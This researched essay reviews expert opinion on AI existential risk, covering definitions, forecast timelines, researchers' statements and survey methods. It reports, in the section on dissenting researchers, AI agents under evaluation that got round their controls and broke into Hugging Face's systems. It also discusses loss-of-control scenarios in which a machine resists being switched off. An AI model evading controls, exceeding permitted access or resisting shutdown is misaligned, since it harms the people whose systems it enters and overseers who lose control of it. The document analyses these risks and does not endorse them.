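# Expert Opinion on Existential Risk from AI as a Long-Term Threat, and the Ethical and International Responses Proposed

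## What "existential risk" and "long-term" mean in this debate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently cripple humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, in 1960. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it a subject of systematic study in the early 2000s.

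Many AI researchers accept that existential risk from AI is possible and describe it as a long-term concern, not an immediate one. People who agree with that description can mean quite different things by it, because neither "existential" nor "long-term" has one fixed meaning. Definitions also vary for the machines whose arrival people try to predict and for the "experts" whose opinions surveys collect.

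### Extinction, disempowerment and global catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by severity, which can be endurable or terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, as endurable because humanity could recover from them, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

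In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) later shortened the definition to a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A new dark age does not count if it eventually ends. Ord distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and a civilisation that survives in a terrible form it cannot escape.

"Potential" is a slippery word to rest a definition on. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the reading on which it means the best future still open to humanity, and rejects it with an example. A dictatorship takes over the world, with technology that will very probably keep it in power until humanity dies out, but there remains about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost nothing. Greaves prefers to work with expected value, which weights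 the value of each possible future by its probability. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X])$$

Here V is value, and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports before the event. The term p_C is p adjusted for the effects of C, p_X is p adjusted for the effects of immediate, painless extinction instead, and α is a large fraction below 1. The event must cause humanity to lose a large share of what it would lose through extinction. Nobody has to know that the loss is permanent, since a high enough probability of permanence is sufficient. The definition assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, which, as Greaves acknowledges, some moral theories dispute.

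Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, and surveys often count it together with extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the wording of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who thinks extinction nearly impossible and a lasting loss of control quite likely can give the same number as someone who thinks the reverse, and no later analysis of that number can distinguish the two views. Disempowerment also does not always amount to existential catastrophe. Greaves allows that another kind of intelligent and sentient being, artificial or not, might replace humans as the dominant species without catastrophe from an impartial point of view. A respondent who took the survey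 question literally would still have to include that outcome in their estimate.

A global catastrophe is very large harm short of extinction, but researchers don't agree on a threshold for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a poll of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, uses a much lower threshold for a "major harm event" than for a global catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study with 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds and could read one another's anonymous reasons before revising their ratings. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count everyone a disaster affects, whether or not it kills them.

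| Source | Date of the opinions | Term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Global catastrophe | Over 10% of the world's people die within five years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Catastrophic harm | For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
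| Grey and Segerie | September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of the world's population affected, with recovery possible |

Ten percent of the world's roughly eight billion people is about 800 million, some 800 times the one million deaths in the Delphi study. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, expresses doubt that anything in recorded history clearly reached the 10% mark. A cyberattack costing a little over $100 billion would be catastrophic on Saeri and colleagues' scale but only a major harm event on the Forecasting Research Institute's. Saeri and colleagues concede that their scale may be uneven, because it equates a permanent slide into authoritarian rule with a million deaths when the equivalent might be nearer to a hundred million. Their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but a catastrophe on their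 scale can fall far short of near-extinction.

### Routes to catastrophe

Grey and Segerie group the dangers by who or what bears the main responsibility, which gives three routes.

In the classic scenario, loss of control, an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Kasirzadeh explains two ideas behind this fear. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running and gather resources. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. It does this without malice, using power that Bostrom explicitly assumed would come from its superior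 intellect.

In deliberate misuse, people use a correctly working AI to do harm, such as engineering a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Humanity would recover from most such catastrophes, but one would be existential if it killed everyone or installed a regime that nobody could ever remove. War between states over AI is harder to classify. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* includes it among five scenarios that researchers asked safety specialists about, and suggests that a country might attack early because it fears a rival's lead in AI.

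The third route is the gradual erosion of human institutions, which can happen without any single AI system misbehaving. Power becomes concentrated among fewer people, AI-generated text and video make it harder to know what is true, and people forget how to do the work they have handed over to AI.

Kasirzadeh also distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Ord's book describes existential catastrophe this way, as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis. A disturbance spreads through connected systems, feedback amplifies it, and past some threshold a modest further shock pushes the whole system into a different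 state. As an illustration, Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which false information has made public argument nearly impossible, insecure household devices are used to attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not try to say where the thresholds lie. But Grey and Segerie, who take gradual risks seriously, note that a collapse from which no later civilisation rebuilds has "an extremely low probability". If so, accumulated damage would usually end in a global catastrophe, and would become existential mainly by leading to a permanent tyranny or some other irreversible condition.

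The distinction still matters for the argument over timing, because it removes the clear line between existential risk and present harms, the damage that AI already does or enables. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as existentially serious. On the accumulative view, some harms of the kind that worry Gebru are the early part of an existential risk.

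### Four claims in one word

A person who calls AI risk "long-term" may mean that the danger will arrive late, that its effects will last, that the evidence for it is weak, or that it deserves less attention now than other problems, and listeners often assume all four when the speaker meant only one.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the same confusion in the literature on AI ethics. Writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mark differences in capabilities (present systems or far more advanced ones), impacts (immediate or distant), certainty (well understood or speculative) and extremity (harms of any size or only the very largest). A 2017 guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date but long-term ones by how advanced the AI was.

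These dimensions do not match the four claims one to one. Priority is not among them because it is what Prunkl and Whittlestone want to explain. Extremity counts against using "long-term" dismissively, since many people who study advanced AI chose it because the harm could be so large. Separating capabilities from impacts also reveals a neglected case, the long-term effects of near-term technology. For example, algorithms already in use could entrench injustices that last for generations.

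This confusion has sidetracked real arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI being near. Etzioni had addressed the date, but in Prunkl and Whittlestone's view the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at the time. A year earlier the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison combines three of the claims: that the problem is remote, that people know little about it, and that work on it is therefore pointless for now. The third follows from the other two only if people cannot usefully prepare for what they have not yet seen.

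A few cases show that each claim can hold without the others. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid ten kilometres wide that will hit the Earth in fifty years. Bostrom thought a body of 3 to 10 kilometres probably big enough to end human life, and thought that people who spotted one in time would have a good chance of diverting it with a nuclear explosive. The danger is late, the evidence excellent and the effect permanent, and hardly anyone would say it deserves no attention this decade. (Whether AI resembles the asteroid is a separate question, since nobody has plotted its orbit.)

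"Long-term" can describe when a threat arrives or how long its effects last. Slow climate damage is long-term in the second sense, since it has already begun and its causes are well understood, but its effects will last for generations. Such lasting harm need not be existential. Bostrom classed moderate warming as endurable, whereas Greaves counts warming as existential if it is so extreme that it permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

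Weak evidence about a danger does not tell us when it might occur. Bostrom's example of an immediate danger with poor evidence is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still calls it an existential risk because people must decide based on what they know at the time.

A researcher could put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and, without contradicting herself, tell a pollster that disinformation worries her most. She may regard disinformation as certain and extinction as only possible, or think that she can do something about disinformation but not extinction. She may believe that her effort should go first to people alive today. She may even agree with Kasirzadeh that disinformation is one of the ways a collapse begins. Her probability estimate and her ranking are separate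 judgments, and we can't infer from either when she expects the danger to arrive. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues' panel took a similar position, placing both false information and dangerous AI capabilities among the five most severe risks of the next five years.

Timing is one of several points that divide people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a structured debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, lists it with three others: how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing every human would stay difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

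### Late compared with which machine?

People who call the danger long-term have some milestone in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Definitions vary, and Kasirzadeh requires only that superintelligence surpass human intelligence, so a system slightly better than people would qualify. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is a much higher bar than AGI because machines must outperform people, not just match them, and must do so at every task.

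The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) treated high-level machine intelligence and superintelligence as separate stages, and the experts they had polled a few years earlier expected a gap of up to thirty years between the two. So researchers with identical expectations could give very different dates for "advanced AI", depending on which stage they meant.

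Even if superintelligence is far off, some existential risks from AI could arise sooner. Most classic arguments about loss of control assume AGI or something beyond it, though Kasirzadeh points out that some writers worry about systems with extreme abilities in a narrow field. Misuse and the erosion of institutions can start with much weaker systems, some of them already in use.

### Who counts as an expert

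Publishing AI researchers are the largest group that surveys reach, with 2,778 in the 2023 survey. They know how the systems work, but most do not study catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine-learning experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Surveys of these researchers may also miss people who find the question silly and don't respond, a problem Astral Codex Ten describes.

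Safety and governance specialists know the arguments best, but they also chose their careers because they already thought AI might be dangerous, so a high estimate from them partly reflects who enters the field. Who is surveyed can matter a great deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, in polling that Müller and Bostrom did between 2012 and 2014, respondents from the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%.

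Staff of AI companies can see systems that nobody outside has tested, but they also have money and reputation at stake. Those stakes could bias them in either direction, since warning that a product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Readers tend to encounter their best-known statements through advocates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, assembles warnings from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in support of a treaty. Such a collection is good evidence that these leaders have voiced alarm, but not of what their employees think on average. Some studies mix groups of experts. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their panellists may hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI.

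A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, whatever their field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and brought superforecasters together with specialists in the various dangers. The specialists gave higher probabilities of disaster in most categories, and the two groups still disagreed after discussion. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a short time, so those records are weak evidence of skill at judging an unprecedented event decades away, but the specialists have no comparable record.

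## How prominent AI researchers have described the timing of the threat

### The distant view in 2015 and 2016

Andrew Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu when he compared the threat to overpopulation on Mars. He gave a more careful explanation in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, saying that an AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", but that he didn't know. His main point was that nobody could do productive work on the problem yet. He saw no path from the software of the time to a malevolent machine, because human-level AI would need quite different algorithms. As evidence, he said that translation systems had already processed nearly all the text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people did. Ng considered job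 losses a bigger worry.

According to the Future of Life Institute, he repeated the comparison at a symposium in December 2015, with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars. The following March, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported him using the Mars version again at a technology conference. His evidence has proved weak, because later systems translate well even though they still need vastly more text than a person does. Inefficient learning was therefore a poor guide to how far off a capability was.

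In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell rejected the comparison between worrying about AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought AI development was more like planning to settle Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe.

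In September 2016, a panel of seventeen experts found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), was the first from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a series that Stanford University plans to continue for at least a century. Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and the panel thought it unlikely that anyone would in the near future. The report covered only the period to 2030, concentrated on a typical North American city and left out military uses.

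The overview of the same report goes further, saying that superhuman robots are not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell objected that the panel had offered no argument or evidence for this claim. The report based its more modest claim on the fact that each AI application at the time required years of specialised research. General-purpose language models have since removed that basis, because they can do many kinds of work without a separate research programme for each.

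Oren Etzioni, who sat on the panel, published a poll in the same month. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the details. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his one question to 193 of its fellows, whom it had recognized for significant and sustained contributions to the field. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty (41%) replied.

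| Answer | Period, counted from 2016 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | To 2026 | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 2026 to 2041 | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | After 2041 | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | – | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded from a poll that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that the poll had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted that answer as evidence that Russell was unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that the same poll could support the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom suspected that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight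 to late dates.

They were right about the inference, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in the year 3000 and didn't care. Only the 20 people who answered "never" ruled out danger from superintelligence, and even they could have feared weaker systems.

Dafoe and Russell overreached a little in citing Bostrom's poll of the most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. That figure combines outcomes that are "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe, so it doesn't show that most of them thought extinction likely. Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. In his reply on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump and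 agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not withdraw his conclusion.

Etzioni made a better argument than the poll when he objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). A machine can be very clever and still do nothing until somebody gives it a task. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2015, but it depended on what developers chose to build, and they have since built agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes companies and consumers using them in 2026 to contact suppliers, negotiate contracts and answer email.

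### Two changes of mind and one sentence in 2023

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said he had once thought the danger from AI was 30 to 50 years away, had later shortened that to between 10 and 20 years, and now thought it might be 10 years or less. These estimates come from 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report of a BBC interview.

Hinton explained the first of these changes in interviews in the spring of 2023, when he left Google so that he could speak freely. For decades he had assumed that making artificial neural networks more like the brain would improve them, but he had come to suspect that they already learned in a better way. One reason was that thousands of copies of a digital network can each train on different material and then share what they have learned directly by exchanging connection strengths, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly,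 in words. The other was that large language models held far more facts than any person knows, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Ng's comparison of how much text people and machines need to process had favored people, while Hinton's comparison of how much knowledge each can store in a given number of connections favored machines. Both comparisons are accurate, but neither establishes when machines will overtake people.

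Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, changed his mind in the same months because chatbots had arrived with a command of language he had not expected to see for a long time. In a later talk, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that researchers had expected AI "in decades or centuries", but that it might take only a few years. He is particularly worried about agency, meaning systems that act as well as answer. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

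Hinton and Bengio mainly revised their estimates of when the threat might arrive. The reasons for thinking a very capable machine might have harmful goals were much the same after 2023 as before, and good chatbots did little to strengthen them. Someone who had rejected those reasons in 2022 could accept everything the two men said about the speed of progress and still see no threat.

In May 2023 both signed a 22-word statement drafted by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CryptoCraft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* also lists as signatories Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a former president of Estonia.

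The statement gives no date or probability for extinction, and it does not describe how extinction would happen or what governments should do about it. People who expected superintelligence in five years and people who expected it in eighty could both sign it. The comparison with nuclear war made the missing date easier to accept, because governments work to prevent nuclear war without knowing when one might happen. The signatories agreed that the risk should be a priority, but the word "alongside" left them free to rank it below pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists who cite the statement as evidence that experts think extinction is near are adding a claim that the signatories did not make.

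### The warnings of late 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote, "by the end of the decade". He was describing his colleagues' beliefs and gave no probability. IBTimes Australia reports that he also told the Wall Street Journal that events would be out of control by the end of 2027 in the more aggressive scenarios.

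Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans as ">10% within the next decade". He said present chatbots pose a low extinction risk. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve their own successors, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it.

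News reports soon merged the two men's claims. 凤凰网科技 attributes Hubinger's figure of over 10% to Coxon, and the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article applies it to "this decade". Hubinger's period runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends around 2030. A 10% chance by 2030 would be a much more alarming claim than Hubinger's.

Hinton's best-known figure comes from a BBC *Newsnight* interview on 9 September, when Victoria Derbyshire asked if he agreed that the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years was above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and he said yes when she repeated the point back to him. Derbyshire supplied both the figure and the period, and Hinton endorsed them as reasonable without claiming to have worked them out. NDTV's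 *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

This was still a change from his estimate less than two years before. *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, reported that in December 2024 he put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% over three decades. Spread evenly, that risk would come to roughly 3.5 to 7% for the first ten years. His later estimate gives nearly the same probability as the 2024 one for a period one third as long.

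Hinton has since repeated that nobody should take the number as a measurement. On 23 September he called 10 to 20%, this time for catastrophic harm, a "gut feeling", according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. In October, according to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he explained that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. In an early November interview, reported in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he denied being a doomer but said he expected a large AI-related accident late in 2026 or in 2027, such as a temporary failure of power or financial systems. That forecast concerns something far smaller than extinction, but it can be checked by the end of 2027.

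Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, made the most urgent of the September statements. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control need not kill anyone, so his statement and Hubinger's are not estimates of the same event.

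By November Christiano had apparently given dates. According to Albeu's *Geoffrey Hinton paralajmëron*, an Albanian report, he told audiences in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI taking control within three years, and a considerable chance of serious problems within six to twelve months. Hinton attended, and said it frightened him to hear that systems far more intelligent than people might be 18 months away when he had been warning of ten years. This account is second-hand and should carry less weight than Christiano's own words in September. It is also a little hard to reconcile with a report from the same month in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in which Hinton expects AI to surpass human intelligence in three to ten years. Hinton seems to take Christiano's date seriously but not to have adopted it.

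None of these people claims that the AI systems now in use could end humanity. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Bengio chairs, concluded that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity, according to IBTimes Australia. Those who call the danger near mean that it may come with systems a few years more advanced. Even a system ten years away would arrive in 2036, while 54 of Etzioni's 80 respondents placed superintelligence in a period that begins in 2041.

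Cynics suspect that staff at the largest AI companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. This does not fit Coxon well, since he left Anthropic shortly before its expected stock market flotation, but his sincerity is not evidence that he is right. Neither he nor Hubinger can speak for everyone they worked with. When Hubinger writes that "we really do earnestly believe" in the danger, he is giving his impression of what his colleagues believe, which only a survey could check.

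### Researchers who reject the date or the danger

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the same Turing Award and for years the head of AI research at Facebook, now Meta, has long rejected the threat itself. Russell quotes his main reason, that there is "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" unless people build them in. Russell answers with instrumental convergence, the idea that having a task to finish is enough to make a machine resist being switched off, even if it has no feelings about its own survival. Magyar Nemzet reports that LeCun has also said AI could save humanity from extinction.

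Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and another member of the 2016 panel, similarly objected that a program clever enough to subvert society to achieve its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agrees that it might understand perfectly well, but argues that it would have no reason to stop, because nobody had made avoiding that trouble part of its goal.

Russell's argument assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues a fixed objective, which today's systems may not do. An incident in July 2026 gives the argument some support. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got round their controls, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times; nobody had given them the goal of breaking into companies. But taking a forbidden shortcut to a goal is different from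 defending one's own existence. Infobae reports that some people see the attack as a preview of worse, while others accuse them of attributing human traits to software that follows instructions.

LeCun also dismisses the percentages as gut feelings, and Hinton agrees, having said on CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess". But Hinton, unlike LeCun, sees this ignorance as a reason for caution, because a low number would be a guess too. The same reply applies to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at zero. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang complained of Hinton's estimate that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", but his own estimate is no more scientific. Hinton adds that Huang has a financial interest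 in selling more chips.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AGI will arrive soon but still sees a need to act. He has argued for years that language models are too unreliable to lead to AGI by themselves. His 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* argues that serious danger doesn't depend on AGI, since unreliable systems can do great harm if they are widely used or fall into the hands of criminals. The best reply to his doubts about speed is the progress of recent years. Hinton points out that communication between AI agents was science fiction until recently and has now happened. Such progress weakens confidence in any long timeline, though it doesn't show that AGI is near.

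Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to take decades to have large effects. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet. Laboratories may improve their methods quickly, but companies still have to turn those methods into products, and institutions have to reorganise their work before the products have large effects. They also argue that a capable system has only as much power as people give it, and that people can limit that power through audits, monitoring and restricted access.

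However, slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so a slow rollout to customers would not have prevented the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the attack was far from catastrophic and that institutions learn from accidents of this size. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article reason similarly, citing the Y2K bug and nuclear power as dangers that people managed by fixing problems as they appeared. Hinton replies that there will be no second chance if AI takes control. Which side is right depends on whether smaller failures come first and teach people enough, and nobody can know that yet.

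Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the claim. In a CNN story that Scripps News republished in September 2026, she argued that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they resemble religious arguments. Her objection is fair for the percentages, because if humanity is still here in 2036, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance can say that the other 90% happened. Individual steps in the predicted scenario are easier to test. Khlaaf notes that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to get in on a USB drive. Stuxnet did get in, however, so the example also supports her opponents.

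Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could go from designing a pathogen to killing people with it. He compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one piece in the wrong order ruins the model. He says designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet laws and supply controls keep the weapons rare. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, answers that an AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a self-improving AI could find methods that nobody has imagined. Investigators could study the mechanism Larsen proposes, but Soares's claim cannot be refuted, which is the problem Khlaaf complained of. Xing calls such appeals "handwaving"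 that cannot support legislation.

### Which meaning of "long-term" each person accepts

Researchers disagree about whether the threat is "long-term" in three of the term's four senses. The exception is the sense of having lasting effects, since nobody in this dispute denies that extinction would be permanent. Few of the researchers addressed all three disputed questions directly, so some of the entries below are inferences from the reasons they gave.

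| Who | Date of the opinions | Is the danger late? | Is the evidence weak? | Does it deserve less attention now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | 2015–2016 | Yes, perhaps by centuries | Yes | Yes |
| Stanford panel | September 2016 | Yes, not before 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| Etzioni | 2015–2016 | Yes, over 25 years | Yes | Yes |
| Russell | 2016–2019 | Probably, over 25 years | No | No |
| Marcus | 2023 | AGI is, other dangers are not | For AGI soon, yes | No |
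| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Yes, large effects take decades | Yes | Yes |
| Hinton | September–November 2026 | No, perhaps ten years or less | For any exact number, yes | No |
| Bengio, Christiano, Coxon, Hubinger | 2026 | No, a few years to a decade | No | No |
| LeCun | By 2019, and since | He rejects the threat itself | Yes | Yes |
| Khlaaf and Xing | September 2026 | They gave no date | Yes | In lawmaking, yes for Xing |

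The phrase "long-term concern" obscures Russell's position more often than the others. He expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away but wanted work on it to begin at once. Khlaaf and Xing are also easy to misread. People may group them with Ng because all three are sceptics, but Khlaaf and Xing object to the evidence, and a shorter forecast for superintelligence would not answer that objection.

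## What surveys say about the date of human-level AI and the chance of extinction

The longest-running series of surveys comes from Katja Grace's group AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The expected date of human-level AI moved earlier in each new round, though by only a year between 2016 and 2022. The median respondent has also put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Both results depend a good deal on how the questions were worded.

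### How the AI Impacts survey works

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts collects the names of researchers who published at leading AI venues in the previous year, rather than picking people it considers experts, and individually emails those whose addresses it can find. Until 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more and a journal.

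| When researchers answered | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 counted | 10% |

The 2024 figures come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and then removed the people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents the same page lists for 2023.

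According to Portfolio, the results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. Their answers long predate the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. The 2023 round had a similar delay, with a preprint in January 2024 and the journal version in October 2025. The "latest" survey in a news story can therefore easily be two years out of date.

In 2023 the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering one pilot group $50 each and another group nothing. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. To keep the survey short, it gave most questions to a random subset of respondents.

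On each question about dates, a respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take until the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The other half see fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each. (The question about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, uses 40 years in place of 50. This was a slip in an earlier round, and the team has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.)

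The team then fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve suited to waiting times, to each person's three pairs. The result is a function F_i(t), person i's probability that the event will have happened by year t. Averaging the curves of all n respondents gives

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

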